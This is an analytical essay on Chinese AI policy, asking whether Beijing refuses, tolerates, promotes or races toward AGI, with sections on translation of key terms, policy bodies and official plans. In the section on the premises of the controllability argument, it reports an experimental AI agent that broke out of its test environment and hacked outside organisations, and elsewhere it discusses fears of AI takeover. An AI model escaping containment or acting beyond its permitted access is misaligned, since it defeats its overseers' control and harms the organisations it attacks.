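# China's Approach to AGI: Does State Policy Refuse, Tolerate or Promote General-Purpose AI?

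## The question, the Chinese terms and who makes AI policy in China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it. Observers disagree about whether the Chinese state wants the same thing. Some say it does not, because the Communist Party would never build something it could not control. But in DigiChina's *Forum* on an April 2025 speech by China's leader, Xi Jinping, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a think tank, wrote that Chinese policymakers looked "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it had economic use and basic safety mechanisms. Matthew Johnson went much further in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describing AGI as a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. The Wire China, in *China isn't racing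 to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), called the picture of an escalating race misleading.

The answer matters outside China because arguments about slowing AI down elsewhere usually rest on a belief about what Beijing will do. The journalist Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) set out the reasoning that people in AI safety keep repeating: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it cannot slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. The argument depends on the third step, a factual claim about another government. Thompson noticed that people who relied on it often began by saying they were not China experts. Those who favour restraint need a belief about China too. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns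 for international limits on advanced AI, pointed to warnings from Chinese officials and scientists.

Misjudging China's approach to AGI in either direction is risky. The English translator of Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from China's military newspaper, notes that a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in November 2024, and that China is a standard reason given for hurrying. The translator argues that the United States risks needless escalation if it overestimates Chinese ambitions, and may be caught off guard if it underestimates how much Chinese strategists have thought about AGI.

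### AGI, superintelligence and a phrase with two translations

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It is a more ambitious goal than AGI, and a government might well want one without the other. Recent American usage has made the term ambiguous. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). An executive order a week later gave regulators 60 days to define the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The US and Chinese governments also agreed that month on a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Lee describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Given the new American usage, this is a dialogue about AI in general.

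Wanting AGI is also different from expecting it soon. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 on whether China is racing, counts someone as "AGI-pilled" if they believe AI will probably surpass people across essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years rather than decades. A government can fund work towards AGI for decades without holding that belief.

The Chinese term is harder to interpret. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and the choice of translation can make a routine sentence alarming. For example, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces. The grammar allows two readings. The state will either "explore development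 paths for artificial general intelligence", meaning it is looking for a route to machines on a par with people, or "explore development paths for general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do many jobs instead of one, as today's chatbots already can.

Specialists disagree about what the phrase means, even within the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates many Chinese policy texts. The translator of CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, an essay by a leading Chinese AI scientist, chose "general purpose AI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses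 after the Chinese. They also said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

That history is good evidence about scientists but weaker evidence about the officials who draft plans, for whom the record is mixed. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of 24 members, first promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023. A couple of months later, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published an article on the term. As ChinaTalk's sceptic points out, the article explained it by contrast with "specialised AI", which favours the modest reading. The state-run Economic Daily defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that Heide quotes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. This definition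 covers more than versatility but does not use human ability as a benchmark.

The wording around the phrase in the new Five-Year Plan gives the ambitious reading a little support. The sentence the forum poster reproduced encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms, then turns to *tongyong rengong zhineng* as something whose path the country has yet to explore. That would be an odd way to describe chatbots already on the market, but the drafters may simply have wanted better general-purpose systems.

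Sometimes the context does show which meaning is intended. Rong and Hu, both of China's National Defense University, use the English letters "AGI" throughout the body of their article, and their editor introduces it as intelligence on par with that of humans. But the English letters alone are weak evidence of that meaning. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and an online community called Way to AGI, which claims 8 million members. Among the hundreds of documents on the community's wiki, Qian found two that discuss AGI as a concept, and most of the rest are about tools and ways to make money. Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses the term differently, for an agent that develops step by step, as a child does. In an interview that appears in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he dismissed most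 company talk of AGI as fundraising.

### Safety, security and two kinds of control

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. In a translation of a policy on AI in manufacturing, CSET warns that the English varies between the two at the translator's discretion. The computer scientist Wei Dai complained, in a comment on fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), that the English version of the 2017 national AI plan used "security" throughout the passage on AI safety, with no attempt to work out which meaning was intended.

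*Anquan* can also cover more than accidents and hackers, because the Party uses "state security" to include political security, cultural security and social stability as well as military matters. The China Media Project interprets all of these as conditions for the regime's continued monopoly on power. When a Chinese official calls for better "AI *anquan*", readers can tell only from the context whether the official is concerned about a model that deceives its developers, a stolen database, or a chatbot that says the wrong thing about the Party.

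"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has two official senses, and Xi used both in his April 2025 speech. He said AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), which is about how the technology behaves. He also said China should build AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which DigiChina's editor glosses as independent of problematic foreign dependencies. This second phrase is about American chips, so anyone who counts every use of "controllable" as a sign that Beijing fears runaway AI will wrongly include a good deal of semiconductor policy.

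### The bodies that make policy, and what they want

The Politburo sets the direction of policy. According to AEI, an American think tank, it holds a half-day study session nearly every month on a topic that Xi chooses. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in DigiChina's forum that these sessions inform the leaders and also let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* traces how one of Xi's slogans about productivity spread down the state hierarchy until officials everywhere were repeating it.

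The State Council, the executive branch of China's government, issued the national AI plan of 2017. In August 2025 it issued AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and research. Its interest in AI is economic growth. Trivium's analysts expect Beijing to have fewer resources in the coming decades, which makes it urgent to raise efficiency and makes AI the obvious way to do so.

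Below it, the ministries want different things.

- **The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)** is the economic planning agency, and it wants orderly investment. Local governments had been building data centres with little regard for demand or the capacity of the power grid. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan read its text on computing as central planners taking back the decision about where capacity goes.
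- **The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)** looks after manufacturing. It followed the 2017 national plan with a three-year plan of its own, which centred on merging AI with industry, as DigiChina's *Translation* of that text shows.
- **The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST)** wants research breakthroughs. It was a backer of Zhu's institute at its founding in 2020.
- **The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** polices online content and decides which chatbots the public may use. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for the CAC to finish its rules and grant a licence.
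- **The Ministry of State Security** runs intelligence and counter-intelligence. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay naming six risks from AI, among them a threat to the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). One of the ministry's worries, by the account of David Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, is machine-written opinion so cheap and so human that someone could turn it out on an industrial scale.

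No single, unified actor makes China's AI policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists and other intellectuals help to frame policy before it reaches Xi. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds no coherent state-led narrative about AI that could transform society. Enforcement is uneven too. The CAC and MOST are the two leading enforcers, and *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 survey that calls their work selective and campaign-style, with bursts of activity that follow orders from above.

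### How much weight a text carries

Because so many bodies publish on AI policy, a quotation attributed to "Beijing" could come from almost any of them. The table ranks the kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Example | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readouts and Five-Year Plans | April 2023 readout on general AI; 15th Five-Year Plan | Priorities for the whole party-state |
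| State Council plans and opinions | 2017 AI plan; AI Plus, August 2025 | Targets, and which ministries must act |
| Ministry rules | Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 | What companies must do |
| Signed essays by ministers | Chen Yixin, September 2026 | What one ministry wants |
| Party journals | *Qiushi* essay on AI risk, November 2026 | Which ideas have become respectable in the Party |
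| State media | People's Daily on general-purpose AI, 2023 | How propagandists explain a higher text |
| City and provincial plans | Beijing's measures on general AI, May 2023 | How local officials understood the centre |

A document can rank high in the table without having legal force. Politburo readouts are not legally binding, whereas a company that breaks a CAC rule can lose its licence. Five-Year Plans influence officials through their careers, because the plans' priorities usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial chiefs, as a commenter on the forum thread about the plan pointed out. Even half a sentence in a plan can therefore influence officials who have never thought about AGI.

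Authoritative statements can also lack detail. The Politburo's 2023 remark on general AI was a single sentence. Within weeks, the city of Beijing had turned it into plans for subsidised computing, shared training data and research on making models follow human intentions, which Heide treats as implementation of the central signal. MIIT responded to the same signal by including "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Lower-level texts are often the best guide to how the people who had to carry out higher-level ones understood them.

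Readers are most likely to read too much into the entries in the middle of the table. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, said the *Qiushi* essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that some may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

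The absence of the word "AGI" from a Politburo text is weak evidence that the leadership has rejected AGI. Helen Toner of CSET observed in DigiChina's forum that the readout of Xi's April 2025 session did not mention AGI or superintelligence. But the readout also did not mention large language models or generative AI, which the CAC had been regulating for two years.

### Four stances and what each would look like

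The Chinese state could take one of four positions on AGI, and each should leave different evidence. It could refuse AGI and stop Chinese developers before they reach it. It could tolerate AGI work and let companies pursue it at their own expense. It could promote AGI as one aim among many, offering money and encouragement on its own terms. Or it could race to reach AGI first, putting that ahead of most other goals.

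| | Refuse | Tolerate | Promote among other aims | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | AGI absent, or named as something to prevent | Vague or silent | AGI listed beside other research and many targets for adoption | AGI at the top, with dates |
| **Rules** | Limits on training powerful models | Controls on public products, few on research | Room for research, with safety duties that grow with capability | Exemptions or fast approval for the leading developers |
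| **Spending** | Only on specialised systems | Nothing earmarked for AGI | Institutes, grants and shared computing, small beside spending on adoption | Chips and money pooled in a few projects |
| **Companies** | Pressure on founders to drop AGI as a goal | Freedom as long as products obey the content rules | Praise, finance and access to leaders, along with supervision | A chosen champion, or a national project |
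| **Diplomacy** | Support for binding limits on development | General talk of risk, few commitments | Cooperation on risk, resistance to limits on development | Rejection of limits, or support only for those that slow rivals |

Some of the most often quoted evidence does little to distinguish between the columns. Heavy spending on putting AI into factories and hospitals fits every column, even the last, since a rich enough state could pay for that and race as well. Official alarm about AI also fits every column. If anything, as the believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues, someone who worries about extinction must already think very powerful AI is possible, so warnings are stronger evidence against indifference than for refusal. Baidu's long wait for a licence is ambiguous too, because it kept a product from the public, but a company can go on training models while it waits.

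Two developments would be stronger evidence of China's position. A rule against *training* models above some level of capability, regardless of their intended use, would point strongly to refusal. If scattered chips and money were suddenly concentrated in one or two laboratories, that would point to a race, especially if leaders changed their tone at the same time. ChinaTalk said it would watch for this combination, and in early 2025 it saw neither change.

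Refusal and racing are easy to recognise. Most of the serious disagreement is over the boundaries of the middle columns. Costigan's reading falls around the border between tolerating and promoting, and Johnson's falls somewhere between promoting and racing. Different parts of the state may also belong in different columns. For example, the CAC could merely tolerate AGI research that MOST funds. Outsiders can also see very little of the defence sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort in 2025, acknowledged having no visibility into it.

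## The argument that the Party will not build an AI it cannot control

People who expect China to refuse AGI mostly reason from the Party's interests, not from anything it has announced. Their argument has four premises, though its proponents rarely set them all out:

1. The Party puts keeping power ahead of everything else.
2. AGI would escape the Party's control, or shift power to whoever did control it.
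3. China's leaders believe this about AGI.
4. They can afford to go without AGI even if other countries build it.

If all four premises are true, Beijing will neither build AGI nor let a Chinese company build it. In most versions of the argument, the first two premises are stated and the last two are assumed.

### Who has made it

One early version of the argument reached the opposite conclusion. In *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, published in the South China Morning Post around 2018, Craig Addison argued that a Party which tolerates no dissent would regret winning a contest for superintelligence. A Chinese web platform had recently withdrawn a chatbot that answered a question about the Chinese dream with "To live in America", and Addison thought a superintelligent system would be far harder to control. But he also thought Beijing had to compete, because the Americans and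 others already were. He accepted the argument's first two premises and rejected the fourth. He considered a compromise in which the government builds a superintelligence and confines it, but he expected a confined system to lose to a foreign one with more freedom.

The best-known advocate of the full argument is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In late 2024 he told CNBC, for *China's AI balancing act*, that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. He was more emphatic in July 2026, just after Donald Trump said that China had "virtually no controls" on AI. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark replied that Beijing "will never tolerate" a Chinese company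 making a new species that would overthrow the government. As evidence he cited China's recent crackdown on AI companions and its law requiring labels on AI-generated content. These measures rebut Trump but only weakly support Tegmark's larger claim, since a company can comply with both and still train more powerful models.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a milder version of the argument about all governments in Shanghai in 2025. He told Yicai Global, in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over, so any country that found a good way to prevent it would happily share the method. His claim is about cooperation on control, and a government could agree with it and still keep building AI.

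### Musk's meeting with Chinese officials

Tegmark supports the third premise with a story about Elon Musk. He says Musk told him about a "high level meeting" in early 2023, where Musk warned Chinese officials that if someone built AGI, it would end up running China instead of the Party. Tegmark told CNBC that the officials reacted very strongly, that some had never considered this possibility, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

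Musk's own account is earlier and more modest. He visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. The following week, he said in a livestream that he had held "very productive discussions" there on AI risks and understood that China would start regulating AI (The Korea Times, 2023). On 12 July he told two members of Congress that he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Party's power. He thought the warning "resonated", according to Butts in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*.

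No Chinese official has publicly confirmed any of this. The official readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), covers electric vehicles and relations with Washington but does not mention AI. Musk also met the ministers for commerce and technology. Reuters reported a visit to Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, which neither side made public, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). If they discussed superintelligence at that meeting, the lack of an official account is not surprising. Tesla published no readouts of Musk's meetings.

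Tegmark's chronology is wrong. China issued the draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's trip, and the final rules in July, about six weeks after it, according to a timeline from MERICS, a German research institute on China. These were not China's first AI regulations either. Companies had been reporting to the government on their recommendation algorithms since 2022, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The journalist Jeremy Goldkorn wrote at the time, in *Editor's note for June 6, 2023* (2023), that Musk was apparently unaware of the draft and seemed to have fallen for an old Beijing trick of flattering foreigners with a feeling of access to the leadership's private thinking.

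Musk had reasons to think well of his hosts, since his Shanghai factory had produced over half of the Teslas sold worldwide the year before. Anna Edgerton of Bloomberg reported that he admitted to "some vested interests in China". Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was one of the two members of Congress on the call. He did not believe that Beijing would be a constructive partner. NTD's *Pro-China Elon Musk Says CCP Concerned About AI Risks* quotes him asking which other international framework it had ever helped.

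The strongest evidence against Tegmark's reading is that officials made it easier to train large models in the weeks after Musk supposedly frightened them. The April draft of the rules would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values", which could have set Chinese developers back by months. The final version in July applied the information controls only to output that the general public could see, as The Star recounts.

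Musk probably did say something like this to a senior official, since he described it publicly within weeks. The only accounts of how the officials reacted are his own and Tegmark's, which is second-hand. Tegmark says some of them had never considered the problem, which suggests that the third premise was false of the officials Musk met, at least in spring 2023.

### Forbidden words, powerful companies and disobedient machines

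The claim that the Party fears losing control of AI can refer to three different fears, and Beijing has dealt with two of them before.

One risk is that a chatbot will say something forbidden. In 2023 this looked like a serious obstacle, because nobody could guarantee what a language model would say. Chinese regulators settled for extensive testing. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus thousands more that the model should decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The testing is expensive but seems to work well enough. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, all of which kept strictly to the official line on the political system and China's territorial claims.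 MERICS took the approval of Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models in August 2023 as a sign that censorship was an obstacle companies could overcome.

The Party also worries about companies that grow too powerful. Regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and forced it to restructure, and Ma largely disappeared from public view. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) attributes a collapse in the number of Chinese start-ups and in venture capital to the wider crackdown, although a slowing economy surely contributed. The episode shows that the Party will accept serious economic harm to discipline an industry, but also that the discipline can be temporary. A history of AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022 and follows it with a "Catch-Up Era", in which Beijing loosened its restrictions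 to revive growth. A government that fears private power in AI may also supervise the companies more closely or own more of the technology itself, neither of which requires giving up AGI.

Only the third fear, of a system that obeys nobody, gives the Party a reason to do without AGI altogether. Some Chinese scientists have voiced this fear in public. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did so in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, which China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026). But China's rules were written mainly for other purposes. In a New York Times article republished by The Star, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted them with California's law, which requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control, and said China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

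People who argue that the Party will not build an AI it cannot control often cite its censorship of chatbots and its disciplining of billionaires. These are good evidence that the Party wants control, but little evidence that it expects a future AI to be beyond anyone's control. If anything, they would give officials confidence in their own methods.

### How well the premises hold up

Few specialists would dispute the first premise, that the Party puts its own rule first. But the same premise supports building AGI as well as abstaining from it. According to Singer, Beijing keeps some AI rules light because growth is important to the Party's legitimacy, and officials do not want to stall it or scare away investors. A leadership that thinks only of its survival has to weigh a possible loss of control over AI against the much more familiar dangers of a stagnant economy and a stronger America.

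The second premise is partly technical, and the evidence for it has grown. In 2024 Tegmark could only argue that researchers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. By July 2026 he could cite an experimental OpenAI agent that had spent four and a half days on an assigned task, broken out of its test environment and hacked into several outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. This is far short of a machine overthrowing a state, but it makes the premise harder to dismiss as science fiction.

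Beijing, however, may expect to manage such systems. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its own AI for fear of a threat to Party rule. She predicted that it would try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory apparatus to limit what AGI could do at home. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation goes further and sees control as one of the goals of Chinese AGI work, because success would let the Party shape how intelligent systems are "aligned, deployed, and exported". If Tegmark is right about the technology, the course both analysts describe would be a dangerous mistake, but that would not make China abstain, because its behaviour depends on what its leaders think they can control.

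The third premise is therefore the crucial one, and it has the least direct evidence. Xi told senior officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", which could refer to any of the three fears. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), doubted that Beijing was "AGI-pilled" at all. He said China's leaders lack the "transcendent view of technology" common in Silicon Valley and see AI much as they once saw the internet, as something to build into schools, hospitals and government offices.

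If Chan is right, the controllability argument is weak, because leaders who do not expect AGI soon have no reason to forbid it and may not recognise when they should. Companies improve their models gradually, and regulators cannot identify a dangerous improvement by testing models with questions about Taiwan.

The fourth premise conflicts with most descriptions of the mood in Beijing. Chan said the biggest anxiety in China now is falling behind, among both job-seekers and policymakers. He traced policymakers' anxiety to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that Chinese engineers were anxious to catch up and that the government was very much motivated by "winning" the technology race.

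Tegmark calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race" because, if nobody can control AGI, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, and a country that abstains gives up nothing. But abstaining alone would not protect China from an uncontrolled American AGI. Fear of uncontrollable AI therefore gives Beijing a strong reason to want everyone to stop, but a much weaker reason to stop first. Tegmark's hopeful scenario also depends on Washington, because both governments would have to restrain their own companies and then press the rest of the world to join them.

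If a careful developer *can* control AGI, not building it could do China serious harm. Chan considered a scenario in which American AI systems began improving themselves and the US lead started to grow quickly. He said that even seizing Taiwan's chip factories would then come too late, because the chips would already be running in American data centres. A government that took this scenario seriously would be unlikely to plan on going without AGI.

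### Cryptocurrency, gene editing and the internet

China has banned or halted technologies before. It closed its domestic cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, and in 2021 the central bank and nine other bodies declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. The authorities drove out Bitcoin miners, although China had more of them than any other country. Some miners carried on in secret, but the state had shown that it would shut down a profitable industry that threatened its control of money.

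Heritable gene editing is the closer parallel, because the worry was about what the technology might do to people. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the next year, and from 2021 the criminal code made it an offence to implant an edited human embryo. In The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, Tegmark gives the related example of human cloning, which is technically feasible but which the world stigmatised so heavily that "it just didn't happen".

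In both Chinese cases, the state banned a use of the technology but not the technology itself. Xi had called on officials to speed up the development of blockchain, the record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies, two years before the final ban on trading, and the central bank was testing its own digital currency. Chinese laboratories continued to edit genes for research and medicine. A similar ban on AI might forbid a particular practice, such as letting AI systems design their successors without supervision, while allowing general AI research to continue.

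China also gave up little by abstaining. No rival was about to gain a military or economic lead by trading Bitcoin or editing babies, and most other governments also disapproved of editing babies. These precedents show that Beijing can stop a technology when the fourth premise is true, but they provide little evidence about AGI, for which that premise is the one in doubt.

The internet is the main precedent against this argument. The Party once saw it as an existential threat, then "brought it to heel", as The Star puts it, through censorship and tight control of the largest internet companies. Schaefer bases her scepticism on this history, saying that people made similar predictions about the internet and "they all proved to be false".

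The comparison with the internet works well for forbidden speech and powerful companies, which the state controlled by putting pressure on people. It works less well for an AI system that has stopped following instructions, because fining a company, arresting a blogger or summoning an executive would not necessarily change what the system does. But the precedent is still relevant to how officials will decide. They have already heard that a new technology would end the Party's control, and they watched the Party bring that technology under control. They will probably be slow to believe the same prediction about AI.

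Beijing's handling of driverless cars suggests a more ordinary response. It encouraged their development, then slowed approvals after a crash in March 2025 killed three students using Xiaomi's driver-assistance system, but it did not abandon the technology. A visible accident with a more general AI system might bring a similar delay, but Beijing could learn from the first accident only if it was survivable.

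### Lack of chips and lack of interest

Two other arguments also conclude that China is not racing to AGI, without assuming that anyone in Beijing is afraid of it.

The first argument is that China cannot get enough advanced chips. This concerns China's ability to build AGI, not what Beijing would do with a better supply. The arguments are easy to mix up. In 2023 DMMF, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned the common claim that China would build AGI if Western laboratories stopped, and cited its chip shortage, its record in cutting-edge research and the challenge that powerful AI might pose to the Party's ideology. A commenter who had spent almost a decade in China called its professed caution "sour grapes", because the country gave up nothing by showing restraint when it was nowhere near building such AI. That objection is weaker now. Chan put the best Chinese models three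 to nine months behind the American ones in May 2026, so China would now give up something substantial by holding back.

The second is that China prefers useful applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made this case in The Wire China. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and considered current methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. The leadership had not made AGI a national priority, they wrote, and it was unclear whether leaders even saw it as desirable. They wrote that the leadership wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. They found no sign of a national AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and argued that American companies were racing one another while using the idea of a Chinese AGI threat to resist regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors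 have since traced how the industry promoted that idea, in work that forms the basis of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

This thesis is often quoted in support of the controllability argument, but the two assume different things about China's leaders. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe leaders whose advisers doubt that AGI is close, whereas Tegmark's argument requires leaders who take it seriously enough to fear it. The arguments also lead to different forecasts. A government that feared AGI would become more restrictive as it approached, while one that merely preferred applications would probably become more interested, because a machine able to do most jobs would be the best application. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke limited their claim to the present, saying that China was not racing at the time.

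Critics dispute that AGI and applications are competing goals. Johnson argues that the Party treats frontier research and widespread adoption as parts of one strategy, with adoption paying for research and justifying it politically. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* states that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. Johnson's general point is sound, since a country can put chatbots in hospitals and pursue AGI at the same time, but some of his evidence is weaker. He says that a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry made AGI part of national industrial strategy, but the phrase he quotes from the readout refers to "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones, which could easily mean products already on sale.

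### ChinaTalk's debate, twenty months later

The fullest debate on these questions is one ChinaTalk published in April 2025 between two invented characters, a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Believer relied on the excitement around DeepSeek, the start-up whose cheap and capable model had startled Silicon Valley that January. Within weeks, its founder had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Bank of China had announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. The investor Allen Zhu, who had called AGI advocates delusional a year earlier, said DeepSeek was almost making him believe.

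The Skeptic played down each of these. Hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The bank's money would also go to robots, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. In his next work report, the premier offered only "the extensive application of large AI models" and phones with AI in them. The Skeptic also noted that Chinese companies and agencies had scattered more than a million new AI chips across small, often underused clusters, which no one who thought AGI was imminent would do.

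ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It also criticised its own question because founders, investors and officials in China want different things. It warned that its arguments reflected the time of writing, and some are now out of date.

The financial comparison has changed the most. In early 2025, leaving aside DeepSeek as a special case, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, roughly 90 times as much. By May 2026, on Chan's figures, the more successful Chinese start-ups were worth $40 billion to $50 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion, still 20 to 25 times as much. DeepSeek, which had relied entirely on its parent hedge fund, was preparing to take outside money. The Skeptic's claim that investors would not back Chinese AGI companies is now doubtful,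 although investors may be paying for chatbots and coding tools rather than AGI.

It is less clear whether the Skeptic's joke that the government's AI programme meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI" still holds. The 15th Five-Year Plan includes a line on *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), which gives it a place in national planning, though a small one compared with all the applications.

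The Believer said that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips, and the Skeptic said that what it lacked was belief in AGI. When Washington later relaxed its export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than China could previously buy, Beijing declined. Chan said in May 2026 that Chinese AI companies "really, really want those chips", but the government did not want to depend on the United States and preferred to build up its own chip industry. He reasoned that a government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could while sales were allowed. So the Skeptic was right about the state, although the companies might have built the clusters the Believer predicted. But the refusal is poor evidence that the Party will not build an AI it cannot control, because Beijing was worried about depending on American suppliers.

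## What national plans and leaders' speeches say about general AI

Six plans and speeches contain most of what China's central leadership said about AI from July 2017 to July 2026. Three of them mention *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), each in no more than a sentence. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation concluded from this limited material in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. Four months later, Kyle Chan concluded in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Beijing did not seem to care about a race to AGI at all.

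| Text | Names general AI? | Operative words | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | Once, in a list of research topics | "Research" its models and theory | AI development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| Xi to the Politburo, October 2018 | No | "Accelerate" new-generation AI | The same formula |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Yes | "Attach importance to" developing it | "Attach importance to" preventing risks, in the same sentence |
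| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | No | Seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI | Safe, reliable and controllable |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Yes, in half a sentence | "Explore" paths to it | Risk management for all AI, two chapters later |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | No | Promote innovation, industry and applications | AI "always under human control"; measures against loss of control |

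Every text includes a safety condition, even those that never mention general AI. Beijing routinely attaches this condition to AI of any kind, so it reveals little about state policy on AGI in particular.

### One research topic in 2017

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 includes a Chinese phrase meaning "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory" in a box headed "Basic Theories". People who believe that China set out to build AGI years ago often cite the plan for this phrase. The box has eight entries, which range from swarm intelligence to quantum computing. The phrase comes at the end of the entry on big data, after language understanding, "creative AI" and decision-making with incomplete information. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) translates it as "common AI data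 models", so someone reading only the English could easily miss it.

The plan contains a more ambitious line, which neither Johnson nor Chan quotes. In a passage on hybrid intelligence, meaning people and machines working as one system, the drafters asked for learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This uses human ability as the measure, which the entry on general AI does not. But the research agenda for hybrid intelligence keeps a human "in the loop", and the goal has no date.

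The plan did set 2030 targets for other goals. By then, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also listed fields where major breakthroughs were expected by that date, including brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. General AI is not named in that list, although the list ends with "other areas". The plan therefore shows little more than that someone involved in drafting it thought general AI was worth studying.

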